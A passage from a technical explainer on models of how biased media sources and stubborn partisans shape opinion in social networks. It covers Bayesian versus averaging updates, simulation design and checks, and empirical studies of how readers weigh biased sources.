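The formula leaves out the number of townspeople, although a larger town has more experience to share. Suppose 1,000 agents take the station at face value and pool everything they know. As in the baseline, they give each bulletin a precision of 0.25 and each person's daily experience a precision of 0.0625, and the errors in their experience are independent.

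All 200 listeners heard the same bulletin, so the town should count it once. The total precision of everyone's experience is 62.5, so pooling it almost eliminates the station's influence: the bulletin gets 0.4 per cent of the weight, and the town's error is 0.01 points. If the townspeople instead double count the bulletin, once for every listener who mentions it, its precision rises to 50 and the error to 1.33 points.

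The same mistake makes agents too confident on a yes/no question. An agent who starts undecided and thinks that each bulletin is right 60 per cent of the time should be 60 per cent confident of a rise after one bulletin reports it. If three neighbours repeat the report and she treats each remark as independent evidence of the same quality, her confidence reaches 84 per cent.

An agent can also hear her own opinion back in conversation and count it as new evidence. Suppose two friends hear the same news bulletin once, and every evening each adds the other's log-odds to her own. Their log-odds double each time, so after five evenings they put the odds at more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of crime rising. A source can have a similar effect by repeating its report.

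*Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes this mistake in its model. Agents send each other messages about whether a harmful event will happen. They consider two hypotheses, that the event is very likely and that it is very unlikely, and update as if each message were a fresh observation of the world, when it only reflects the sender's current belief. Proper Bayesians who knew this and all started undecided would stay undecided.

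Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. An undecided agent is equally likely to send either message. If she predicts the event, an undecided recipient who follows Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 0.82 and will probably pass on the same prediction. A town can reach agreement in this way without any evidence.

Giachini and colleagues then add lobbyists, who always support one hypothesis and have a budget that limits how many messages they can send. One lobbyist with a large enough budget can persuade the whole network, especially if the agents are open to new information. Two lobbyists with equal budgets on opposite sides often keep opinion swinging until the simulation ends. Lobbyists do better by saving messages for the end when they have a strong influence on the agents. If the agents influence each other more strongly, it is better to send messages early so that the agents repeat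 them.

### Why models mix Bayes' rule with averaging

To avoid double counting, an agent has to work out what is new in each remark. She must consider what her neighbour heard on the radio, what he heard from other people, and whether any of it originally came from her.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that this calculation is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. This holds even if agents tell each other their exact probabilities, and even if the task is only to distinguish near-certainty of one answer from near-certainty of another. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) proves that when agents see only each other's yes/no choices, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

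One way to update exactly is to list every combination of private information that the agents might have, and cross out those that conflict with what they have said. For 30 agents with one yes/no clue each, the list starts with more than a billion combinations. Hązła and colleagues show that the task becomes manageable in a transitive network, where each agent also observes everyone her neighbours observe. These results concern the worst case, so a modeller with ten agents can often still use exact updating.

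Most modellers instead let agents apply Bayes' rule to outside evidence and then average their beliefs with those of their neighbours. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009) note in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* that averaging would be optimal if two people had independent, equally precise estimates with normal errors. A first conversation between strangers may meet these conditions, but once both have talked to the same third person, their estimates are no longer independent.

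Averaging also wastes evidence. If two friends have independent reasons to be 80 per cent sure of something, they should both become 94 per cent sure once they compare those reasons, but averaging leaves them at 80. Averaging does prevent the runaway confidence of the friends who added their log-odds, because an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in the group.

### Learning a source's slant from coin tosses

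A group at the University of Melbourne has developed the most detailed series of models that combine the two steps. *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents* (Low and Melatos, 2021) models a newspaper as a biased coin. Each toss is one editorial, heads and tails are the two political directions it can lean, and the chance of heads, $\theta_0$, is the newspaper's slant, which the agents try to learn.

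The agents therefore learn about the source, not about the issues it covers. In the town example, an agent who finds that $\theta_0$ is 0.6 knows that the station reports a rise on six mornings out of ten, but that alone doesn't tell her whether crime is rising. In these papers, the truth that agents learn or are misled about is the source's slant.

Each agent spreads her belief over 21 possible values of the slant, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Let $x_i(\theta)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to the value $\theta$. Everyone sees each toss and first applies Bayes' rule, multiplying $x_i(\theta)$ by $\theta$ after heads or by $1-\theta$ after tails, and rescaling. Call the result $x_i'(\theta)$. Agents then respond to pressure from the people they know:

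$$x_i^{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto\max\left[0,\;x_i'(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{d_i}\sum_jA_{ij}\bigl(x_j'(\theta)-x_i'(\theta)\bigr)\right]$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are political allies, −1 if they are opponents and 0 if they don't know each other. $d_i$ is the number of people $i$ knows. The learning rate $\mu$, which is at most 0.5, sets how strongly those people influence $i$. Agents move towards their allies' beliefs and away from their opponents', and the maximum stops any probability from becoming negative.

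For example, take an agent who is undecided between slants of 0.6 and 0.3, and whose only contact is an ally certain of 0.3. With $\mu=0.25$, heads raises her belief in 0.6 from 0.50 to 0.67, and her ally's influence returns it to exactly 0.50. Tails would instead lower it to 0.36, and her ally's influence would lower it further to 0.27. If the contact were an opponent, heads would still raise her belief to 0.67, but the opponent's influence would then raise it to 0.83.

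Allies who all follow this rule eventually learn the slant, typically within about a thousand tosses. Opponents can prevent each other from learning it. If two opponents both favour 0.6, the more confident one can push the other's belief in that value down to zero. Bayes' rule can't raise it again, since zero multiplied by anything is zero, so the excluded agent settles on another value. Low and Melatos found that agents often reached such wrong conclusions faster than others reached the right one. An agent with two allies who opposed each other might never settle on a value.

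In *Vacillating about media bias*, Low and Melatos (2022) looked for agents who alternate between long periods of certainty and periods of doubt. They simulated every connected network of three or four agents that contained both allies and opponents, running each one 10,000 times. None of the three-agent networks produced this pattern, but 15 of the 41 four-agent networks did. In one of these, an agent's opponent was certain that the slant was 0.75, which kept the agent's belief in 0.75 at zero. Her two allies wavered between 0.6 and 0.75. Occasionally, a run of heads made the allies confident enough in 0.75 to outweigh the opponent, and the agent began to doubt again. The alternation continued after ten million tosses.

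### One partisan among 99 persuadable agents

*Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents* (Bu and Melatos, 2023) adds stubborn agents, called partisans. In its main example, the true slant is 0.6, and the network has 99 persuadable agents and one partisan who is certain that the slant is 0.3. All the agents are allies of one another, and $\mu$ is 0.25.

The persuadable agents agree with one another after about ten tosses. After about 2,000 tosses, they have ruled out every slant except 0.6 and 0.3, but their shared belief fluctuates between the two for the rest of the simulation. Over the next 8,000 tosses, their average estimate is close to 0.6 for 86 per cent of the time, close to 0.3 for 0.04 per cent, and near neither for the other 14 per cent.

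A single partisan can do this because of the averaging step. The partisan is one of each agent's 99 neighbours. Every round therefore moves at least 0.25/99, or 0.25 per cent, of the agent's belief to the partisan's value of 0.3, so the agent can never rule that value out. Each tails multiplies the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 by 1.75, and ten in a row would be enough for everyone to favour the partisan's view. Such a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting at any given toss, but less extreme runs have a smaller effect much more often.

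With more partisans, the persuadable agents spend longer at the false value. Bu and Melatos found that the typical length of a stable period rose sharply once partisans made up about 60 per cent of the network. Above about 80 per cent, the persuadable agents rejected the true slant. Partisans who disagreed with one another shortened the stable periods.

Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, apply the same rule to students' opinions of how good an AI tool is at their assignments, rather than to opinions about a newspaper. Some students learn from the marks the tool earns them, and the rest rely on what their classmates think. When they all trusted each other, everyone reached the right answer, but a single stubborn student or teacher with a wrong opinion could keep the class wavering. When they all distrusted each other, every student settled on an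 answer, but only about 16 per cent got it right.

### When partisans win outright

Horstman, Melatos and Farokhi (2025), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies*, derive a formula for whether the agents keep wavering or settle on the partisans' view. It applies to networks of allies whose partisans all hold the same false view, $\theta_p$. The persuadable agents waver indefinitely if

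$$D(\theta_0\,\|\,\theta_p)>-\ln\rho(W)$$

and settle on $\theta_p$ if the left side is smaller. The terms are as follows.

- $D(\theta_0\,\|\,\theta_p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Berk's theorem. It measures how much evidence an average toss gives against the partisans' view, and equals $\theta_0\ln\frac{\theta_0}{\theta_p}+(1-\theta_0)\ln\frac{1-\theta_0}{1-\theta_p}$.
- $W$ is the matrix of weights that persuadable agents give to their own and each other's beliefs when they average. The weights of an agent who knows partisans add up to less than 1, because the partisans receive the rest.
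- $\rho(W)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W$. If everyone is almost sure of $\theta_p$, one round of averaging multiplies their remaining doubt by about this factor.

Horstman and colleagues show that $\rho(W)=1-\mu\lambda_p$. Here $\lambda_p$ is the smallest eigenvalue of another matrix, the persuadable agents' part of the graph Laplacian, with each row divided by the agent's number of contacts. It measures how closely the persuadable agents as a group are tied to the partisans. In a large, dense network it is roughly the fraction of partisans, $f$, and the condition becomes

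$$D(\theta_0\,\|\,\theta_p)>-\ln(1-\mu f)$$

The reasoning is easiest to follow when everyone knows everyone. Suppose the persuadable agents are almost certain of $\theta_p$ and give the true slant a tiny probability. In each round, the tosses raise the logarithm of that probability by $D$ on average. Averaging with the partisans then multiplies the probability by $1-\mu f$, which lowers its logarithm by $-\log(1-\mu f)$. If $D$ is larger than this reduction, the agents increasingly doubt $\theta_p$ and their false agreement breaks down.

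The agents can't settle on the truth in either case, because a single partisan keeps adding belief in the false value. The next table gives the share of partisans needed to make a false view permanent when the true slant is 0.6, using the approximation for large, dense networks.

| Slant the partisans believe in | Share needed if $\mu=0.25$ | Share needed if $\mu=0.49$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4% |
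| 0.4 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 36% |
| 0.2 | No share is enough | 65% |

The 70 per cent in the third row fits the sharp change that Bu and Melatos found between 60 and 80 per cent. Horstman and colleagues put the minimum for partisans who believe in 0.4 at about 15 per cent in their simulated networks, even with $\mu$ at 0.49. Partisans are most effective when their claim is close to the truth, because the tosses then give little evidence against it.

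### Sources that pull opinion part of the way

The coin model's agents waver between two answers. In models that average positions on a scale, a stubborn source usually leads to a compromise.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard tool in sociology, gives each person a private opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that does. A person repeatedly sets her expressed opinion to a weighted average of her private opinion and what her contacts say. Out, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, add media sources with fixed opinions. If everyone has $d$ equally weighted contacts and hears one source with opinion $z$, the average expressed opinion settles at

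$$\frac{\bar s+\beta(d+1)z}{1+\beta(d+1)}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average private opinion and $\beta$ sets the source's influence. This has the form of the well-mixed formula, with private opinions in place of evidence. Like Sobkowicz's model, this one contains no evidence about the truth, so it can't show whether a source misleads people.

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, $\bar s$ is 0.4, $z$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.1 and each person has nine contacts. The average opinion then rises to 0.5. If a second source at 0.2 has 40 per cent of the audience, the average rises only to 0.42. With only the first source, giving everyone 99 contacts instead of nine would raise the average to 0.58, but only because the model assumes that a source's weight grows with a person's number of contacts. A modeller who thinks that sociable people rely less on the media would need to change that assumption.

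When people have different numbers of contacts, Out and colleagues can give only upper and lower bounds on the average, and these can be very wide. If people have between 3 and 99 contacts in the one-source example, the lower bound is 0.06 and the upper bound is above the top of the scale. Their simulation results on real and artificial networks nevertheless stayed close to the theory.

They also compare a stubborn source with one that updates its opinion like everyone else. In a town of 1,000, the source that updates can raise the average opinion by at most 0.15 per cent, from 0.4 to 0.4006. If nobody is stubborn, the expressed opinions in this model always add up to the same total as the private ones, so a source that updates counts as only one more person.

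In another version, people discuss a series of topics, and their final opinion on each becomes their private opinion on the next. The sources also move, each staying a fixed percentage above or below the new average. With the two sources described earlier, the higher one reaches the top of the scale after eleven topics. These sources respond to their audience, so their views aren't fixed. If a single source stayed at 0.6, the average would go from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, closing half the remaining distance each time. Because people keep replacing their private opinions, the average eventually approaches the source's view, as it did in the town without evidence.

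In *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media*, Chen, Farokhi and colleagues (2025) return to agents who estimate an outlet's slant, but on a continuous scale. Each belief is a mixture of normal distributions, so an agent can think the outlet probably leans left but may lean right. After reading an article, she moves the centre of each distribution a fraction $g$ of the way towards what she read, then averages her beliefs with those of her contacts. Without stubborn agents, the average estimate approaches the true slant.

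If everyone gives one stubborn agent the same share $c$ of their weight when averaging, the formula for the long-run average reduces to

$$\frac{g\,\theta_0+(1-g)c\,\theta_p}{g+(1-g)c}$$

where $\theta_0$ is again the true slant and $\theta_p$ is the stubborn agent's opinion. Suppose these are 1 and −1, and $c$ is 0.05. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the articles' random variation had a variance of 0.1 or 1, which makes $g$ about 0.62 or 0.27. The average estimate would be 0.94 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The less clearly the articles reveal the outlet's slant, the more a stubborn agent can distort what people think of it.

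### Forceful agents who sometimes listen

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi model people who meet in pairs. Each person starts with one piece of information, and the truth is the average of these pieces. When two ordinary people meet, they usually both adopt the average of their opinions, and if everyone does this, society reaches the truth. A forceful agent can change the other person's opinion without changing her own.

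Acemoglu and colleagues assume that forceful agents sometimes listen. They prove that all agents then converge on one opinion, which depends on who happens to meet whom and when. Suppose a society has two people, and the forceful one listens at only one meeting in ten. At the other meetings, she draws the other person halfway towards her opinion without changing her own. On average, her initial opinion gets 91 per cent of the weight in the final agreement, compared with 50 per cent if she always listened.

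In a larger society, the damage depends on whom the forceful agents listen to. If people mix widely, forceful agents hear a range of opinions, which moderates the views they spread. The expected error then disappears as a well-connected society grows, provided the number of forceful agents is fixed and none of them directly reaches a large part of the population. If society consists of separate clusters, forceful agents mostly hear from people they have already influenced, so their opinions stay extreme. When a forceful agent learns only from a small group and is the group's only link to everyone else, all the group's members gain the same extra influence, even those who never speak to her.

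A source with fixed views doesn't update on what other agents say, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A single such source would bring everyone in a connected society to its view, as a lone stubborn agent does in the early averaging models. With several sources that disagree, opinions would never settle.

### Which results depend on averaging

The wavering in the coin model comes from averaging probabilities. Horstman and colleagues mention an alternative, geometric averaging, in which agents average the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose the one partisan is 99.9 per cent sure that the slant is 0.3, the 99 others consider only 0.3 and 0.6, and $\mu$ is still 0.25. If everyone averages log-odds, the persuadable agents' log-odds for the true slant settle around 69, with typical fluctuations of about 9, so they stay certain of the truth. An exact Bayesian who knew that the partisan never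 responds to evidence would ignore him.

How much influence a source gains from conversation also depends on averaging. Someone who missed a bulletin but hears a neighbour repeat it accurately should respond as if she had heard it herself, so Bayesian agents would also spread the station's influence. But they would not count the bulletin again when a second neighbour mentioned it. In the town without evidence, averaging brings everyone to the station's figure, while exact Bayesians who are as uncertain about the station's bias as about crime would go only halfway, however much they talked. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this kind of limit when explaining why they chose a non-Bayesian model.

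Other results still hold when the rule changes. In a network of allies without partisans, Horstman and colleagues find that everyone settles on whichever of two slants has the smaller divergence from the real tosses. Berk's theorem predicts the same for a single Bayesian who considers only those two slants.

Combining the two rules can create an error that neither produces alone. A Bayesian who thinks the truth is fixed gives each new observation less weight as she becomes more certain, but the weight she gives her neighbours when averaging usually stays the same. In the model by Chen and colleagues, $g$ would then shrink towards zero, and the formula would give the stubborn agent's opinion, however small $c$ was. They avoid this by adding a little uncertainty to every belief in each round, which keeps $g$ above zero. Without this kind of correction, a simulated source may appear to outweigh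 unlimited evidence only because the agents have stopped using that evidence.

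## Running the simulation and checking it

When listeners doubt the station, have their own experiences and talk to their neighbours, no simple formula gives everyone's opinion, so a modeller has to simulate the town. A program with a bug can produce a divided town as easily as a correct program can. It helps to write a single program in which every feature can be switched off, because several of the reduced versions have exact answers to check the results against.

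### The full algorithm

The agents estimate the change in crime, $\theta$, in percentage points. Each agent has a table of probabilities with a row for every value of $\theta$ she considers and a column for each kind of station. An honest station reports the true value of $\theta$ plus a random error, while a slanted one reports the same figure whatever the true value is.

1. Set the true value of $\theta$ and the rule that generates the station's reports.
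2. Give each agent a prior over $\theta$ and an initial trust in the station, and multiply them to fill in her table.
3. Set the strength of the filter, $f$. List who listens to the station and who talks to whom.
4. Each day, draw one report, which all the listeners hear, and a separate experience for each agent.
5. Update every table with the rule below, and rescale it to add up to 1.
6. When everyone has updated, move each table a share $\kappa$ of the way towards the average of the neighbours' tables. Restore the tables of any stubborn agents.
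7. Record the results, and return to step 4 until the last day.
8. Repeat the whole run with new random numbers.

The rule in step 5 is

$$X_i'(\theta,k)\propto X_i(\theta,k)\,P(e_i\mid\theta)\,P(s\mid\theta,k)\,\bigl[f\,X_i(\theta)+(1-f)\,U\bigr]$$

where $k$ is the kind of station, $e_i$ is the agent's experience and $s$ is the report. $X_i(\theta)$ is the total of a row, and $U$ is 1 divided by the number of rows. Agents who don't listen use only the first two factors. Since each table covers the facts and the station together, the program keeps the link between the two beliefs that Laputa loses.

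### What to record

Call the mean of agent $i$'s table her estimate, $m_i$.

| Outcome | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Mean error | Average of $m_i$ minus the true value |
| Spread | Standard deviation of $m_i$ across agents |
| Share near the source | Fraction of agents with $m_i$ within 0.5 points of the station's figure |
| Trust | Average total of the "honest" column, with listeners and others kept apart |
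| Time to settle | First day after which no estimate moves by more than a chosen amount |

The mean error is useful only alongside the second measure, because a town split into equal camps 3 points above and below the truth has a mean error of zero. For a yes/no question, Assaad measures accuracy in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between an agent's probability and the right answer (1 or 0).

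The spread of opinions among agents doesn't show why they disagree. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated two groups that observed different parts of the same world. The groups' predictions differed even in a control version where the agents had no rival theories to choose between. The paper therefore records theory choice, numerical disagreement and accuracy separately.

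### A small run

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| True change in crime | 0 |
| Station's reports | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 |
| Each agent's daily experience | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 4 |
| Values of $\theta$ in the table | −10 to 10 in steps of 0.05 |
| Prior for $\theta$ | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 |
| Initial trust | 0.5 |
| What agents expect of an honest station | Normal, mean $\theta$, standard deviation 2 |
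| What agents expect of a slanted station | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 |
| Agents | 100, of whom 20 listen |
| Filter | Off ($f=0$) |
| Conversation | $\kappa=0.3$, towards the average of the whole town |
| Length | 365 days, with random seeds 1 to 50 |

The first run is best done without noise, so that the results don't depend on the random numbers. The station then reports exactly 3 every day and every experience is exactly 0, but the agents still expect random errors. After the first update, a listener's trust should fall from 0.5 to 0.285 and her estimate should rise to 0.38. The first day's conversation lowers her estimate to 0.29 and raises everyone else's to 0.02. If conversation is switched off, her trust is 0.027 after ten days and 0.0003 after thirty.

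Three results from earlier sections test the other parts of the program.

| Test | Settings | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value limit | Trust 1, no filter, no conversation, no noise | Listeners at 2.395 after a year, approaching 2.4 |
| One-report limit | Trust 1, $f=1$, no experience or conversation; prior mean −0.75 and standard deviation 0.1; source at 0.6 with standard deviation 0.4; table from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | Estimate stops at −0.67 |
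| Well-mixed mean | No Bayesian updating; each day listeners move 5% of the way to 3 and everyone moves 1% of the way to 0, then $\kappa=1$ | Town average of 1.5 |

The last test can model the station and the truth as two stubborn agents, one certain of 3 and the other certain of 0. Mixing 5 per cent of a stubborn agent's table into a listener's table moves her estimate exactly 5 per cent of the way to that agent's value.

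### Faults in the stored beliefs

As in the coin model, once a value's probability reaches zero, it can never rise again. In one test by Bu and Melatos, the coin always landed tails, and the persuadable agents came to assign a probability of 99.5 per cent to the correct slant, 0, and 0.5 per cent to 0.3, the single partisan's view. After 500 tails, Bu and Melatos inserted one artificial heads. A coin with a slant of 0 can't land heads, so every agent immediately became certain of 0.3. If simulated agents abandon a strong belief in one step, the modeller should check for a likelihood of exactly zero.

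Computers also create zeros by rounding, a fault called numerical underflow. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish a probability from 1 once the difference is below about $10^{-16}$. The average listener in the yes/no baseline reaches that point in about four months. After a year, 287 consecutive contrary reports should bring her back to even odds, but a program that has rounded her probability to 1 will keep it at 1 however many she hears. Storing logarithms avoids this, and Hallgren and colleagues do so for their agents' support for each theory. The program should subtract the largest logarithm from all of them before converting them back.

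If the rows of the table are too far apart, opinions stop at the nearest row. With steps of 0.1, the agent in the one-report test ends at −0.7 instead of −0.67. A safe rule is to keep the step no larger than the smallest standard deviation that matters. The face-value listeners end the year with a standard deviation of 0.09, so steps of 0.05 are fine. If the table were too short and stopped at 2, those listeners would end at 2 instead of 2.4. A large probability in the last row is the warning sign.

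Some programs save memory by keeping only the mean and variance of each belief, which fails when an agent considers two separate values plausible. At one point in Bu and Melatos's main example, an agent gives a 9 per cent probability to a slant of 0.6 and 91 per cent to 0.3. Ignoring her neighbours' influence, ten heads in a row should raise her average estimate to 0.60. If the program replaces her belief with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, the ten heads raise her average estimate to about 0.48, a value she had already ruled out.

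### Order, seeds and stopping

Every agent must finish step 5 before any agent starts step 6. Otherwise, agents late in the list hear opinions that already include today's news, while those at the top hear yesterday's opinions. Results also differ between valid update orders. In the well-mixed test with $\kappa=0.3$, the town's average settles at 1.41 if agents respond to evidence and neighbours simultaneously, and at 1.43 if they respond to the evidence first. With evidence first, listeners are at 1.62 before each day's conversation and 1.57 after it, so a modeller should state when the program records results.

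Bu and Melatos reset their partisans' beliefs twice in every step, once after the coin toss and once after the exchange of opinions. If a simulation omits this, a fixed-view source can start learning like everyone else and have hardly any influence on a large town.

The number of runs matters more than the number of agents. In the face-value version of the small run, with noise, the listeners' average at the end of the year has a standard deviation of 0.084 between runs, because all twenty hear the same bulletins and share their random errors. Within a run, their estimates differ by only about 0.042. Treating the twenty as independent would give a standard error of 0.009, which is about nine times too small, and adding listeners would make the understatement worse. Averaging over 50 runs gives a valid standard error of 0.012. Hallgren and colleagues also use 50 runs, and calculate their margins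 of error by resampling whole runs. They reuse the same observations in every version they compare, so that the differences between versions aren't due to luck.

Slow change can look like a settled state. Bu and Melatos count an agent as settled if her belief changes by less than 1 per cent over the next 99 steps. The average opinion in a town with no evidence of its own, where one person in a hundred listens to the station, would pass this test at about 2.5 per cent, although it was still rising towards 3. A second run that started at 6 per cent would reveal the mistake, because its average would still be a full percentage point above the first run's.

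Bu and Melatos similarly gave copies of a network different starting beliefs but the same coin tosses. After 500 tosses, the copies' average estimates differed by no more than 0.00001, so the starting beliefs no longer mattered, even though opinions kept fluctuating. Agents in such a model never settle, so it is more informative to report how long they keep one view. In a run of a million tosses with one partisan, the agents held steady 80,698 times, for an average of 5.4 tosses each time.

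### How long a time step lasts

A step has no natural length, so the modeller has to decide what happens in it. In Sobkowicz's model, each agent gets one chance per step to meet the source, and processes the report with probability $p$. If agents forget nothing, plotting opinion against $p$ times the number of steps should give the same curve for every $p$, which is another check on the program. With forgetting, the curves differ because agents' beliefs also change while they ignore the source.

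In the coin model, allies typically need about a thousand editorials to learn a newspaper's slant. Reading that many would take nearly three years with a daily paper or 19 years with a weekly one, and the newspaper could easily change owners in that time.

The number of conversations per report can change the outcome as well as its timing. By Horstman and colleagues' formula, partisans who believe in a slant of 0.3 must make up 70 per cent of the network to win outright when $\mu$ is 0.25 and agents exchange opinions once per editorial. The share falls to 37 per cent with two exchanges per editorial, and to 11 per cent with a weekly paper and daily conversation, because more frequent exchanges give partisans more influence without adding evidence. A modeller therefore needs data, perhaps from media diaries, on how often people encounter a subject in the news and how often they discuss it.

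Changing the time step from a day to a week requires converting every rate. Seven independent reports have seven times the precision of one, but seven daily moves of 5 per cent of the remaining distance towards the source cover about 30 per cent of the original distance, not 35.

### What a simulation can establish

A program can pass all these tests and still reveal little about real people. Philosophers of science have debated this mainly over a result Kevin Zollman published in 2007. In his simulations, scientists chose between two options, as in the propagandist model. They found the better one more often when each shared results with two neighbours than when all of them shared with each other. Zollman suggested that more isolated researchers might be preferable where accuracy matters most, and other philosophers repeated the idea.

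Zollman's two options succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, using at least 10,000 runs for each. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the sparse network's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse network found the better option in every run and the full network in 99.12 per cent, but the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the full network.

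The advantage never reversed, and it grew when studies were smaller. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard and data are scarce. In those cases, they add, more stubborn or exploratory scientists could prevent a premature consensus without restricting the flow of data. They regard such models as "how-potentially" stories, which draw attention to something that might happen in real communities and deserve more weight if the result survives changes to the model.

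Frey and Šešelja take a stricter view in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. They argue that showing how something is possible can be worthless, and illustrate this with a borrowed joke model that proves people should drink alcohol all day by leaving out liver disease, drink-driving and every other harm. They criticise Rosenstock and colleagues for settling for this kind of possibility, although the latter had explicitly claimed more. Their main demand is still reasonable. They want modellers to vary the parameters and also replace the unrealistic assumptions, to find out which of them produce the result.

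In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018), Frey and Šešelja tested Zollman's model under different assumptions, including that the better theory becomes more successful as scientists work on it. The sparse network did better only if scientists switched theories as soon as the rival looked better. If they waited ten rounds, or treated theories of similar success as equally good, its advantage disappeared or reversed. However, when Frey and Šešelja selected the runs that resembled the history of research on stomach ulcers, the sparse network did better again. They also found that one of Zollman's results, in which strongly opinionated scientists did better in the full network, depended on when he stopped the simulation, because every network reached the right answer given enough time.

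How agents communicate is another assumption to vary. Assaad gave groups of ten simulated scientists the same evidence and let them share it directly, average their beliefs, state only which answer they favoured, or not communicate at all. Groups that shared evidence or averaged beliefs were generally more accurate than groups that did not communicate, depending on the conditions, but groups that stated only an answer were generally less accurate. Anyone who claims that conversation helps or harms a town therefore needs to specify what people pass on.

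Weatherall and colleagues defend their propagandist model in the same terms that Rosenstock and colleagues use for theirs, and the two papers have two authors in common. They argue that the model shows more than what is possible, because historians have documented the tobacco industry using very similar methods. The model also gives an answer to what would have happened without the propaganda, which history can't settle.

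The historical record supports the assumption that propagandists select real findings, but not any particular threshold, such as 24 per cent, because the threshold depends on the details of the studies. The official's drift towards the false view also depended on her taking the forwarded studies at face value. The model therefore shows what selective sharing could do to an audience that doesn't correct for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real audiences correct for it.

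## Comparing the model with how people respond

Almost every model so far predicts that a biased source will change some people's opinions, so finding such a change doesn't help researchers choose between them. They need to measure responses for which the models make different predictions. The table compares five listeners estimating how much crime has changed.

| Listener | If the station exaggerates more | If it keeps repeating itself | After the reports stop |
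|---|---|---|---|
| Takes reports at face value | She moves further, in proportion | She approaches the station's figure | She keeps her opinion until other evidence changes it |
| Is unsure how large the bias is | She moves further, in proportion | She stops part of the way | The same |
| Suspects that distant claims are guesses | Beyond some distance, she moves less | She keeps moving, but slowly | The same |
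| Filters reports through her own belief at full strength | She moves further, in proportion | All the reports together count as one | She is too certain for other evidence to change much |
| Expects crime to return to its usual level | She moves further, in proportion | She stops part of the way | She gradually returns to the usual figure |

Another useful comparison is between reports that fit a source's known slant and reports that go against it.

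### When a newspaper goes against its slant

Suppose a newspaper endorses the Democrat in 95 per cent of the races where the Democrat is the better candidate, and in 70 per cent of the races where the Republican is better. It endorses the Republican in the rest. An undecided reader who knows these figures becomes 58 per cent sure that the Democrat is better after a Democratic endorsement. After a Republican endorsement, she becomes 86 per cent sure that the Republican is better. A reader who thought the paper was unbiased would react equally strongly to both endorsements, and one who dismissed the paper would react to neither.

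Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, looked for this pattern in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They compared readers polled before their newspaper published its endorsement with readers polled after. Those polled after were more likely to support the endorsed candidate. Endorsements of Democrats had less influence when they came from left-leaning papers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and endorsements of Republicans had less influence when they came from right-leaning papers than from neutral or left-leaning ones.

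Readers therefore seem to know something about their newspaper's slant and allow for it. However, a surprising endorsement may also attract more attention. If readers skip predictable editorials, the same pattern would appear even if they did not weigh any likelihoods. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on who read each endorsement.

### Choosing between biased sources

Calvert's argument that a like-minded adviser can be more useful applies to sources that sometimes make false reports. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (2018, published in a journal in 2021), Charness, Oprea and Yuksel tested whether people choose well, and included sources for which a less like-minded adviser is the better choice.

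The 344 subjects, at a university laboratory in California, guessed whether a ball drawn from an urn was green or orange. They knew the mix of colours in the urn and could consult one of two computerised advisers, whose habits they also knew. In half of the main problems, the advisers could make false reports. The green-leaning adviser always reported a green ball correctly but called 30 per cent of orange balls green, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. If 70 per cent of the balls are green, someone who follows the green-leaning adviser is wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the other, because the green-leaning adviser makes mistakes only on orange balls, which are rarer.

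In the other half, the advisers never made false reports but could stay silent. The green-leaning adviser identified 70 per cent of green balls and only 30 per cent of orange ones, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. The orange-leaning adviser was the better choice, leaving the subject with an error rate of 9 per cent, against 21 per cent with the green-leaning one. A subject who guesses green when she gets no advice already gets the green balls right, so she needs the adviser who identifies more of the orange ones.

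Subjects chose the better adviser 64 per cent of the time when advisers could make false reports, and 52 per cent when advisers could stay silent. In easier problems, where one adviser was plainly more informative, subjects chose the better one 89 per cent of the time, so most understood the task.

Allowing for up to two departures from a rule, 70 per cent of the subjects fitted one of four rules.

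| Rule for choosing an adviser | Share of the subjects who fitted a rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more informative one | 35% |
| Always choose the one that leans towards the likelier colour | 35% |
| Always choose the one that leans against it | 17% |
| Choose the one most likely to give a conclusive report | 13% |

Subjects chose like-minded sources even when the question was the colour of a ball, to which nobody has a political attachment, so people can seek out such sources without wishing to protect their opinions. Many subjects thought that this rule was a good strategy. A modeller who sees someone choose a like-minded source can't tell whether that person is reasoning as Calvert describes or matching the source to their opinion out of habit. The modeller can tell when the sources omit facts, because the habit then leads to the wrong choice.

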